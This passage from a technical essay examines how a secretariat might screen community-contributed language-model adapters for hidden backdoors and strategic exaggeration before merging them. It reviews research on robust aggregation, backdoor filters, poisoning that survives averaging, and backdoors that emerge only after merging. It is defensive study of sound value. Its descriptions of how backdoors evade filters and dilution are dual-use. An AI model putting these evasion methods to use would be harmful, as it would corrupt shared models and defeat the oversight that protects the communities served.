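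They tested this on a task where a model learns to read handwritten digits. The training set had many examples of some digits and few of others, and there were 20 participants and no attackers. The table shows the model's accuracy when all participants held similar data, when each held different data, and when the organiser used buckets of two:

| Rule | Similar data | Different data | Different data, with buckets |
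|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that a model with accuracy below 90 per cent has learned only the two or three most common digits. An organiser who saw a score of 89.9 per cent might not realise that the model had failed to learn most of the digits. Similarly, a combined model could do well on most letters from the valley while doing badly on those from its smaller communities.

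Bucketing recovered much of the loss, partly because training takes many rounds. A participant whose update has little effect in one round may share a bucket with different neighbours in the next, but a one-off merge has only one round. The example's six submissions can be paired in 15 ways. The pair containing the 0.9 always has the highest average, so the median of the three averages always excludes it. Averaged over all 15 pairings, the result is 0.32, slightly worse than the median without bucketing.

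Centred clipping kept its accuracy in this test because it shortens unusual updates instead of excluding them. It would therefore preserve more of a minority's updates than Krum would, but it also leaves a dishonest update of normal length unchanged.

### A limit that no rule can beat

A better rule might seem to be the answer, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every rule has an unavoidable error. Let ζ² limit the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient, the change it would like to make to the shared model, and the average gradient of all honest participants. Let μ measure how quickly a participant's loss grows as the model moves away from the one that suits it best. For any training method, there are then cases in which

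error ≥ constant × δ × ζ² / μ

The error is how much worse the combined model does for the honest participants, on average, than the best model for them. The bound doesn't depend on computing power or training length.

The proof compares two situations in which the organiser receives identical submissions. Suppose nine communities send 0.2 and one sends 1.0. If all ten are honest, the right answer is their average, 0.28. If the tenth is an attacker posing as a community with unusual views, the right answer is 0.2. Any rule has to give the same result in both cases. The safest choice is 0.24, which is wrong by 0.04 either way. If the tenth submission were 1.8, the unavoidable error would be 0.08.

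A large ζ is a nuisance when participants train a model to read handwriting, and the organiser may be able to reduce it with better data. But when communities contribute their values, ζ measures their disagreement, which the scheme is meant to bring into the model. An organiser could make ζ small by admitting only communities with similar views, but then there would be little reason to include ten of them. The theorem also strengthens the case for Jiang and colleagues' view that an honest outlier and an attacker may be impossible to tell apart by their updates.

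The theorem describes the worst case, so a particular scheme may do better. It also assumes that the organiser sees only the submissions, so it doesn't apply to one who has surveyed the tenth community's members.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that the error can disappear when a single model suits every honest participant. They argue that this is usually possible with large models, which have enough capacity to fit everybody's data. That's plausible for knowledge, since a model can learn one community's crops without forgetting another's. But no single answer suits two communities that want opposite answers to the same question. The organiser could reduce the conflict by having each office tell the assistant which community a letter comes from. The model could then learn to respect elders' rulings in the hills and court rulings in the town, and the same weights might satisfy both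 communities.

### How the filters perform in tests

Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, including this one on small pictures of animals and vehicles. The attack success rates are averages over three kinds of backdoor:

| Rule | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, different data | Accuracy without attackers, different data |
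|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 61.7% | 53.6% | 85.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.6% | 49.6% | 70.9% |
| AlignIns | 2.2% | 1.8% | 83.8% |

Multi-Krum stopped few of the attacks and lowered accuracy by 14 points when there were no attacks. AlignIns did much better on both counts. But its direction and sign checks were not enough by themselves. In a test on different data with one kind of backdoor, the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time when the system used only these two checks, and 1.7 per cent when it also clipped the submissions that passed them.

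"Different data" has a narrower meaning in this experiment than it would in a community scheme. One client has more pictures of ships and another has more pictures of dogs, but they all label dogs the same way. Communities with different values may answer the same question differently, and the experiment doesn't include that kind of disagreement.

Another approach checks for submissions that are too similar to one another. An attacker has good reason to send several. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) found that adding attackers raised the attack success rate on image classifiers in all 30 settings tested, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed that malicious updates to a language model tend to point in much the same direction when they share a goal, while honest updates tend to point in many directions.

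The system builds a network of clients, linking two if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8. It then describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to all the others in the network. A clustering algorithm looks for a group with similar numbers that contains more than half of the clients, and the server ignores any client outside that group.

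Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on adapters for three language models with about 7 billion weights each. They used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and 20 rounds of training. In one task, a trigger made the model answer negatively. With Llama 2, the attack success rate for five kinds of backdoor ranged from 44 to 92 per cent under plain averaging and was zero for all five under FedGraph.

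| Filter | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 19% | 50% |
| FreqFed | 23% | 52% |
| FedGraph | 96% | 2% |

FLAME and FreqFed, two older filters that group updates by similarity, rejected honest updates more often than malicious ones. This can strengthen an attack, because honest updates dilute it.

FedGraph did less well in some other tasks, leaving attack success rates of 15 to 21 per cent in a few settings where the backdoor caused refusals or made the model comply with harmful requests. The results may also depend on how well the models had learned their ordinary task. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 353 with FedGraph and over 100,000 with the other three methods. A working model of this size normally scores far lower than any of these on ordinary text.

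More varied data made FedGraph less accurate. In the same task, Chen and colleagues changed how unevenly they divided the data among clients:

| How the clients' data differed | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Very strongly | 85% | 5% |
| Strongly | 94% | 3% |
| Slightly | 98% | 1% |
| Not at all | 92% | 3% |

For the backdoor hardest to detect, very strong differences between clients' data reduced detection to 56 per cent and raised wrongful rejections to 15 per cent. The slight decline in the last row may have the opposite cause, since even honest clients will produce similar updates if they have the same kind of data. With four attackers, 20 rounds give only 120 honest updates for each backdoor, all from the same six clients, so the small percentages are uncertain.

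For the river, this method would replace one kind of unfairness with another. Three hill villages might share a customary law and a language, and the same volunteer might have trained all their adapters. FedGraph could mistake that similarity for collusion. It could also miss a single dishonest adapter, which would have no colluding adapters to resemble. The method would be most useful if the estate had enrolled several invented communities, but somebody would still have to find out whether the similar adapters came from real neighbours.

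### When the majority is contaminated

Honest communities may unknowingly share a problem, for instance if several download the same tampered public dataset. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied this case by training adapters for two language models with 7 billion weights, using ten clients that all followed the rules. When 10 per cent of the training data was poisoned and spread across the clients, the attack success rate was between 93 and 99.5 per cent. Poisoning 2 per cent of the data was enough to bring the rate above 70 per cent.

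They explain this as a weak signal that grows when the server adds the updates together. A simplified calculation shows the effect in a diverse scheme. Suppose k of n updates contain the same planted change of length s, and every update also has a part of length σ that reflects the client's own data and points in its own direction. After averaging,

planted part = (k/n) × s

individual parts ≈ σ / √n

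Averaging preserves what the submissions share while weakening what is specific to each. If all ten communities are affected and the planted part of each adapter is a tenth as long as the individual part, that ratio rises to nearly a third in the combined model.

Zhao and colleagues measure the planted signal by splitting the combined update into a part along the backdoor's direction and the rest, then dividing the squared length of the first by that of the second. They estimate the direction by subtracting the average clean update from the average affected one. A screener can't do this because it requires knowing which clients are affected.

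They then tried three defences. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but both failed once most clients did. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before taking a median or a similar robust average, failed even when only a minority of clients had poisoned data.

FreqFed's success here seems to contradict its poor result in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where four of ten clients were malicious. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave all the clients similar data, so the honest updates resembled one another and the poisoned ones stood out. This explanation is uncertain because the experiments also differed in their models, attacks and length of training. If it is right, FreqFed did better in the setting that least resembles a community scheme.

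The threshold of one half is especially a problem when communities have few sources of data. If six of the ten communities had used the same poisoned translation of a public dataset, the four that had written their own examples would be the outliers, and a filter would reject their clean submissions as anomalies.

Most of these experiments used fixed triggers and easily recognised responses. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) reports that a planted tendency to refuse selected harmless topics, which is closer to a hidden value change, passed several of these filters, including multi-Krum and AlignIns.

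### Trusted references and smaller groups

Defenders of these methods can reply that the screener could compare each submission with data it trusts, or compare communities only with similar ones, instead of treating the majority as the standard. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier work on both approaches. They note that a server can overcome the problem of diversity if it holds all the training data, which it doesn't in federated learning.

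The secretariat could try a smaller version by training a reference update on a few hundred examples it trusts. In the six-submission case, suppose those examples reflect the common view in the valley and produce a reference of 0.25. The honest minority's update is then 0.65 from the reference, while the dishonest update is only 0.10 from it. The reference has replaced one majority view with another, and the honest minority is still the one at risk.

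Separate references for each community work better. Suppose the secretariat builds each one from an independent survey of the community's members, and gets 0.85 for the community with unusual views and 0.30 for the community that the dishonest contributor claims to represent. Both submissions are now 0.05 from their references, so both pass. The check correctly passes the honest minority's submission but still misses the dishonest update. It is also now a version of the matched reference fine-tune, because it compares each submission with its own reference instead of with the other submissions.

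Grouping has a similar effect. Ye and colleagues proposed it as a way to handle conflicting preferences, and it does reduce the disagreement ζ² within each group. However, it can also raise the share of attackers δ, and the unavoidable error depends on the product of the two. Suppose the secretariat divides the ten communities into two groups of five, and disagreement within each group, measured by ζ², is a quarter of what it was overall:

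| Dishonest submissions | δ before | δ in the affected group | δ × ζ², compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 20% | Half as large |
| Three, all in one group | 30% | 60% | Half as large, but no rule's guarantee applies |

Grouping clearly helps when there is only one attacker. But if a group contains three dishonest submissions and two from honest communities, the dishonest ones are the majority, and a robust rule would favor them over the honest ones. An attacker could arrange this if contributors choose their own groups. If the secretariat instead groups submissions by how similar their updates are, the three dishonest adapters may end up in a group of their own, and the secretariat again has to decide whether a small group with unusual views is honest.

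A group also needs at least three members for the median to withstand one dishonest member, and at least five for Krum's guarantee to hold. If a community is unlike any other, the secretariat would have no group to compare it with, and would have to examine its adapter by other means or admit it unchecked.

A more promising option is to compare the adapters on a subject where their declarations give them no reason to differ. When the secretariat tested the hill community's fine-tune on water disputes, it found a tilt of 28 percentage points towards the estate. It could calculate the same figure for all ten adapters. If the other nine fell between −12 and 13 points, roughly the spread expected by chance when each percentage is based on 100 disputes, the hill community's adapter would stand out. Disagreements between the communities about elders and lenders would not affect this comparison.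 Even if the estate controlled three of the ten adapters, the median would still come from honest ones. However, the secretariat would have to choose the subject first, and it would need to ask the hill community about old water rights before treating the 28 points as evidence of dishonesty.

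## Overstating a community's values to move the average

Strategic exaggeration leaves no difference between what a contributor declares and what its fine-tune does, so most of the checks described so far would miss it. Suppose a community thinks elders should usually have the last word in family quarrels, and its contributor submits an adapter that always gives elders the last word, with a declaration that says so. A backdoor scanner looks for a trigger or a planted response, and this adapter has neither, because it takes the same position whenever the subject comes up. Model diffing would put "elder" near the top of its list of differences, which is consistent with the declaration. Even a reference fine-tune trained from the declaration would match the adapter, because the declaration contains the same exaggeration.

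### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Take a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that an elder's ruling counts for nothing and 1 means that nobody may question it. Five communities hold the positions 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the combined model takes their average, 0.4. If the last contributor reports 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average becomes

(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.48

The result is now 0.12 from what its community wants, down from 0.20. The median is 0.4 in both cases.

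Without the upper limit of 1, the contributor could get exactly what it wanted by reporting 5 × 0.6 − 1.4 = 1.6, where 1.4 is the sum of the other positions. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single participant can move an average to any point in this way, in any number of dimensions. Adapters have no natural upper limit, but clipping can limit the length of an update.

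A participant can be tempted to overstate its values without any ill will. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who want only a model that works well on their own data. In one example, four participants train a model that consists of a single number. The first wants it to be 0 and the third wants it to be 2. With honest updates, training settles at 1.25. If the first participant triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94. The first participant's loss then falls from 1.56 to 0.88, and the third's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

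The other communities have the same incentive to exaggerate. In a related model with many participants, Chakarov and colleagues find that when everybody scales their contributions to suit themselves, the result is less accurate for all of them. On the scale from 0 to 1, the five communities could end up reporting 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and then none could gain by changing its report alone. The average would still be 0.4, but only by luck, and the organiser would have five extreme adapters and no record of what any community thinks. Since behaviour isn't linear in the weights, a mixture of extreme adapters also might not behave like a moderate one.

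### What a median can promise

The median, which the previous section used to filter outliers, can also remove the reason to exaggerate. The community at 0.6 is already above the median, so reporting a higher value would not change the result. Reporting a value below 0.4 could only move the median further from what the community wants. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

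This argument assumes *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each participant has one favourite point and likes a result less the further it lies from that point in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask participants only for their favourite point. He showed that every such rule that is strategyproof, efficient and treats participants alike takes the median of the reports, possibly with some fixed ballots added, as long as there are fewer fixed ballots than participants. If the organiser wanted the assistant to lean away from elders' authority, it could add two ballots at 0 to the five reports, which would lower the median from 0.4 to 0.3 without giving anyone a reason to lie.

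The promise that nobody can gain by voting dishonestly depends on single-peaked preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may rank the options in any order, every voting rule without an element of chance has at least one of three defects: one voter always decides, only two outcomes are possible, or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Preferences about elders could easily have two peaks. For example, a community that has seen half-measures produce rulings nobody enforces might want elders either to settle a quarrel completely or to stay out of it.

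Even where using the median works, it blocks sincere changes as well as lies. If the last community really came to want 1.0, the result would stay at 0.4.

### Several values at once

A fine-tune changes many values, but Moulin left the two-dimensional case open. The obvious extension is to take the median separately for each value. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 proof that in two dimensions this method, optionally with fixed ballots added, is the only strategyproof rule that treats voters alike and changes its result only slightly when a report changes slightly. It prevents individuals from gaining by misreporting their values, but contributors who coordinate their reports can still gain.

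It also assumes that participants care about each value independently. Suppose the hill community wants strong elders and a strong right of appeal, both at 0.8, but cares most about keeping the two in balance. The other four communities report 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for elders and 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for appeals. If the hill community reports honestly, the medians are 0.7 and 0.2, which gives it powerful elders and hardly any right of appeal. If it reports 0.3 for elders, the medians are 0.3 and 0.2, which it may well prefer. In that case the community gains by understating its support for strong elders, and a screener who looks only for extreme positions would miss the lie.

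Taking the median of each value separately can also produce a result nobody wants. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three voters divide a budget among three items, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. The median for every item is zero, so the result is to spend nothing. The geometric median would give each item a third of the budget.

A minority of voters can't move the geometric median as far as they like, but it is not strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a voter can, by lying, reduce the distance between their true views and the result by a factor that has no upper limit. Large gains are possible only when the voter's views fall in a very particular place, and the gain is limited when there are many voters whose views follow a common distribution. The limit is higher when voters disagree much more strongly about some dimensions than about others.

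El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn of a vicious circle. A strategic voter gains by reporting a position closer to the line along which the others are most divided, which makes the reports look more polarised and gives the next voter a stronger reason to do the same. If the valley were most divided over elders, contributors might end up submitting adapters that differ on elders but hardly reflect what their communities think about lenders or water. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest stretching the space before computing the geometric median, so that a strong pull on a polarised issue counts for less, but they leave open how much to stretch it.

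### Why a median of weights is different

An organiser could take the median of each weight across the submitted adapters, but Moulin's guarantee would not hold. Contributors care about what the combined model does and have no favourite value for a particular weight. The effect of one weight also depends on the others, which is the same problem as in the example of elders and appeals, but with millions of dimensions.

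The smallest possible adapter shows the problem. Let A and B each be a single number, and let the model's position on elders be their product:

| Contributor | A | B | Position, A × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Third, honest | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Third, exaggerating | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

If the third community reports its values honestly, the medians are A = 0.6 and B = 0.8, and the combined model's position is their product, 0.48. If it exaggerates, the median of A rises to 0.75 and the position becomes 0.60, which is exactly what the third community wants. The median of the three positions would be 0.4 in both cases. The organiser could fix this example by multiplying each adapter's A and B before taking the median, but in a real model later layers process the result further, and the weights still interact.

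Something similar to the budget example can happen with model weights. If three communities' training changed mostly different weights, the median of nearly every weight would be close to the base model's value, and the combined model would reflect none of the three communities.

To use a median safely, the organiser would have to measure each fine-tune's positions on agreed scales, take the median on each scale and train a new model to match. A backdoor in a submission would then have no direct route into the new model. But the new model would lose everything the scales don't measure, such as the details of the hill community's customary law. That knowledge is a large part of the reason for asking communities to train models.

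### Truthful reporting in language-model training

Researchers have studied these incentives mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the people giving feedback try to steer the result.

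Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two participants and two possible behaviours. The first behaviour is worth 0.5 to each participant, while the second is worth 0.75 to one of them and nothing to the other. A method that maximises the total value picks the first. If the participant who prefers the second behaviour claims that the first is worthless to them, the reported totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the method picks the second. The dishonest participant gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.5. They also prove that in the worst case, one dishonest participant can make an existing method almost useless for the group by overstating a preference about something that matters to nobody.

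They also prove that strategyproofness has a price. With k participants, any fully strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most

1/k

of the best possible total satisfaction. With ten communities that is a tenth. The proof treats training as an election and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result. If one participant always decides, the other nine may want the opposite. If only two outcomes are possible, both may be worthless to everybody.

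The method they propose escapes this limit through stronger assumptions. Each participant's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and the organiser must be able to set every feature independently of the others. The method estimates each participant's weights from their comparisons, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. A participant can then gain at most about

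constant × κ × √(d/n)

by lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per participant, and κ is smaller when the comparisons cover the possible behaviours well. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. But the method also falls short of the best result by an amount that shrinks only with the number of participants, roughly as √(d/k). To halve that part, the organiser would need four times as many communities, which the valley doesn't have. The assumption about features is also doubtful for values, since more respect for elders may be impossible without less respect for courts.

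Another approach is to charge for influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, and divides the cost among them. Each group reports its preferences and its size. Without payments, they show that a group can nearly always gain by misreporting, for example by claiming to dislike its least favourite answers more than it does. Their remedy extends a standard payment rule from auction theory:

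payment = others' best total without this group − others' total in the chosen model

Each group thus pays for the satisfaction that its presence costs everybody else. In the example with five communities, let the cost to a community be the square of its distance from the result:

| Last contributor's report | Result | Own cost | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, honest | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
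| 1.0, exaggerated | 0.48 | 0.014 | 0.068 | 0.082 |

The exaggeration still moves the result, but now it costs more than it is worth.

Sun and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with two groups. In one task, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. The candidate models were made by mixing the weights of models each trained for a single preference, which is similar to a community merge. Groups gained by overstating their size and by claiming to dislike what the other group liked. When payments were added, honesty was the best strategy in every case they report, although they tested only these two kinds of lie.

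The full rule requires n extra rounds of training for n groups, each leaving out one group. When merging adapters, leaving one out takes only arithmetic, but someone would still have to measure how satisfied every community is with each version. The rule also assumes that money is worth the same to everyone. A poor village might be unable to afford influence that an estate could easily buy. Chakarov and colleagues propose payments that balance out among the participants, so the organiser keeps nothing. In their tests on images and text, these payments removed the incentive to alter updates, including under a median-based rule. Their proof, however, covers a much simpler training problem than that of a language model.

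Fairness rules can create incentives of their own. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, had survey-based predictors like those in APPA score a small model's answers, and compared four ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that favours groups with poor past scores. The table shows one of their experiments, in which the model ranked answer options and the scores measured how well its ranking matched each country's:

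| Rule | Evenness across groups | Average score | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The adaptive rule gave the most even scores and the highest mean, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served group. Many of the other results were nearly tied. Srewa and colleagues did not test a dishonest group or a median.

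Under their formula, a dishonest group could probably gain weight by understating its scores. Suppose four groups report scores of 0.8 and a fifth consistently reports 0.2, although the model serves it just as well. The scores are uneven enough to switch on the adaptive weights, and the fifth group's weight rises to about 99 per cent. Understating by only 0.1 would achieve nothing, because the server uses a plain average when the scores are similar. Since each group calculates its scores privately, the server can't tell a badly served group from one that pretends to be.

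### Asking the members

All this work treats a group's true preferences as private. A community's values are easier to check, because the screener can ask the members. In the example, the screener would survey the fifth community, place its answers on the same scale as the fine-tune's, and compare the community's 0.6 with the fine-tune's 1.0.

A sample gives only an estimate. If members' positions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average over n randomly chosen members is

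0.25 / √n

With 100 members surveyed, the standard error is 0.025, and the 95 per cent margin is about 0.05 either way. A report of 1.0 would be far outside that margin. A report of 0.64 would probably pass, but it would move the average of five communities by less than 0.01. A survey of this size can therefore limit the damage without catching every exaggeration, as long as contributors don't all exaggerate in the same direction.

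If the screener flagged every submission outside the 95 per cent margin, it would wrongly flag at least one of ten honest communities about 40 per cent of the time. A margin of three standard errors, or 0.075, would reduce this to about 3 per cent. The fine-tune's position is also an estimate, so the margin has to be somewhat wider in practice.

A larger sample can't correct the bias caused by people refusing to answer. If 40 per cent of members respond and average 0.7, while the other 60 per cent would average 0.5, the true figure is 0.58, but the survey gives 0.7 however many people it approaches. Women or tenants may decline, or give the expected answer, if an elder sits in on the interview. Members may also exaggerate if they know that the survey will limit what their contributor can submit, since they too want the combined model to move their way. An earlier survey, carried out for another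 purpose, avoids this incentive.

The screener also has to decide whose answers count. Suppose the hill community has 200 adults. The 80 who head landholding households average 0.7 and the other 120 average 0.45, so the overall average is 0.55. A contributor who submits 0.7 has exaggerated if the community means all the adults, but has reported accurately if custom lets only household heads speak for it. The same question arises for people who have moved to the city or married in from another valley. Even if the contributor and the screener agree on who the members are, they may summarise the members' views differently. If 60 per cent of members are at 0.9 and the rest are at 0.2, the average is 0.62 and the median is 0.9. The contributor should therefore state in the declaration who belongs to the community and how their views were summarised, and the secretariat should agree to both before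 it sees the adapter.

Some communities may not exist at all. If the last contributor in the example enrols under several names, it no longer needs to exaggerate to move the median:

| Names used | Median, all reporting 0.6 | Average, all reporting 0.6 | Average, all reporting 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Payments don't solve this either. Sun and colleagues' rule discourages a group from overstating its size, but it takes the list of groups as given. In the five-community example, a contributor who reports 0.6 under two names would move the result to 0.43 and lower its total cost, including both payments, from 0.050 to 0.039. The rule charges each name for the harm its report does to the others, and it counts the contributor's other name among them, even though that name isn't harmed.

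A survey can expose an invented community, but not if the contributor supplies the list of people to interview. The secretariat could draw a random sample from the whole valley and ask people which community they belong to. If a community really makes up the 5 per cent of the population it claims, the chance that none of 100 people mentions it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The answers also give a rough check on the size of real communities. The survey would not show that the estate had paid for the adapters of three real communities, so the secretariat also has to ask each community who trained its model and who paid for the work.

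## Testing the combined model

Once the secretariat has chosen which adapters to admit, it averages them into the model that the district offices will use. Any hidden value change that the earlier checks missed enters that model with a coefficient of 0.1. Averaging may have made the change harmless or left it as strong as before, and the secretariat can't tell which from the submitted adapter's behaviour.

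### A tenth of the weights, but not of the behaviour

Suppose the assistant can settle a dispute in two ways: leave the estate's intake untouched, or make the estate share the water. It computes a score for the first settlement and chooses it if the score is above zero. The base model's score is −2, so it makes the estate share. A dishonest adapter adds a push to this score, and the other nine adapters don't affect it. After averaging,

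combined score = −2 + 0.1 × push

| Push | Submitted fine-tune: score | Settlement | Combined model: score | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | Intake untouched | −1.4 | Water shared |
| 40 | 38 | Intake untouched | 2 | Intake untouched |

Both fine-tunes favour the estate every time, so a screener who only counts settlements can't tell them apart. In the combined model, the weaker fine-tune has no effect, while the stronger one works as well as before. The screener might be able to see the difference in the weights, since a stronger fine-tune will often need a larger update, which clipping would then shrink.

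Starting scores vary across real disputes, and some are close to zero, so even a weak push would change a few settlements. The effect of a slight, general tilt will therefore tend to shrink roughly in proportion to its coefficient, but the effect of a backdoor trained far beyond the threshold may not shrink at all.

### A backdoor as a difference between two fine-tunes

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolate the planted change by training two models for the same task, one with the backdoor and one without:

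backdoor vector = weights of the backdoored fine-tune − weights of the clean fine-tune

The dishonest update is the clean update plus this vector, so a merge of ten equal contributors gives

combined model = base model + average of ten clean updates + 0.1 × backdoor vector

A screener can't calculate the vector without the clean twin, which a matched reference fine-tune can only approximate. But researchers who have both models can measure how much of the backdoor survives.

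Pawlak and colleagues did this with image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. They merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all trained to sort pictures into the same 100 classes. The trigger was a small patch covering 1 per cent of the picture. They compared an arbitrary fixed patch with one that exploits a weakness already present in the base model, and tested a strengthened version of each attack. The table shows the attack success rate after merging on two sets of pictures:

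| Trigger | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fixed patch, strengthened | 12% | 29% |
| Base-model weakness | 27% | 84% |
| Base-model weakness, strengthened | 97% | Almost 100% |

Averaging removed the simplest backdoor and barely affected the strongest. In all eight cases, accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that of a merge of ten clean models, so an organiser who tested only performance would not have detected any backdoor.

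The nine clean models can't dilute a weakness they share with the base model. Patches of this kind had some effect even when every merged model was clean, so part of the measured success doesn't come from the dishonest submission. A screener who finds a trigger in the combined model should therefore try it on the base model before blaming a contributor.

Dilution also depends on what the other contributors trained their models to do. In merges of six models with coefficients of 0.2, the unstrengthened attack on the base model's weakness succeeded 35 per cent of the time on CIFAR100 when all six had learned the same task. It succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time when the other five had learned different tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs. Pawlak and colleagues explain that updates for different tasks hardly overlap and so interfere less with the trigger. A community scheme falls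 between these cases because its contributors train the same kind of assistant but give it different values, so a varied group of contributors may offer less protection than ten similar ones.

Backdoors can also reinforce one another. Adding a second backdoor vector raised the success rate of the first. The increase was large when the patches differed only in position or random seed, and smaller when they targeted different classes or tasks. Two dishonest contributors with similar aims might therefore help each other without coordinating. However, Pawlak and colleagues cite earlier work in which merging several backdoored models sometimes cancelled out their backdoors.

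This overlap suggests a defence in which the organiser plants a simple backdoor in a model of its own, calculates the vector and subtracts it from the combined model. In one setting, this cut the unstrengthened attack's success rate from 27 to 11 per cent on CIFAR100 and from 84 to 51 per cent on ImageNet100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. The strongest attack still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues call the method a simple baseline and leave open whether any of their results apply to language models.

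### Repairing the combined model

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, propose a more elaborate repair, which works on a model's *features*, the list of numbers it computes for a picture just before it picks a class. Their starting point is a regularity in models fine-tuned from the same base. If one mixes the weights of two such models, the features of the mixture are close to the same mixture of their features:

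features of [(1 − α) × model 1 + α × model 2] ≈ (1 − α) × features of model 1 + α × features of model 2

The error is at most

α(1 − α) × λ × ‖δ‖² / 2

where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and λ limits how sharply the features curve as the weights change. The approximation is therefore best for models that are close together. It also fits the example of the two settlements, where the score changes in proportion to the weights and the jump comes only when the model makes its choice.

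The defender needs a set of ordinary labelled pictures, in this case 10,000, but doesn't need to know the trigger, the guilty contributor or whether there is one. The method, called Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), has three steps:

1. Split the features into a part that the combined model needs for correct answers and a small remainder. Then learn an artificial disturbance of the input that strongly changes the remainder while leaving the picture's meaning intact. This disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger.
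2. Train an "anti-backdoor" model to give correct answers despite the disturbance, including when its features are mixed with those of the combined model.
3. Mix the anti-backdoor model into the combined model, with a share α for the former and 1 − α for the latter.

Zhu and colleagues tested LFPM on merges of six CLIP models, each trained for a different task. One contributor planted a trigger that made the combined model mistake any car for one particular make. Accuracy is the average over all six tasks:

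| Fine-tunes | Attack success before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98.4% | 0.5% | 63.6% | 58.7% |
| Adapters | 86.1% | 3.8% | 58.4% | 54.5% |
| Full, attacker prepared for LFPM | almost 100% | 2.4% | 62.7% | 57.1% |

In the first of these tests, Pawlak and colleagues' subtraction left a success rate of 64 per cent and lowered accuracy to 43 per cent. LFPM did far better on both measures.

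The average loss of five points was spread unevenly across tasks. In the full fine-tunes, accuracy on everyday objects, scenes and pets fell by less than half a point, but it fell from 62 to 46 per cent on satellite images and from 43 to 33 per cent on traffic signs. One possible reason is that these two tasks least resemble the general photographs used for the repair. If something similar happened on the river, the secretariat might remove a backdoor but make the model less accurate for the two communities whose letters were least like its own examples.

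The repair can also dilute what the communities contributed. For adapters, Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives the combined update a direct weight of only 0.2. More of it may survive because the anti-backdoor model starts partly from the combined model. In image classification, labels show what the repair must preserve, but water disputes have none. A tilt towards the estate might also rely on the same features as the declared respect for custom. Nobody appears to have tested LFPM on language models or on values.

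### Harm that appears only after merging

*Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a harmful behaviour can be absent from every submitted language model and appear only after an organiser merges them. Something similar could happen by accident, through the cross terms created by averaging the small matrices A and B separately.

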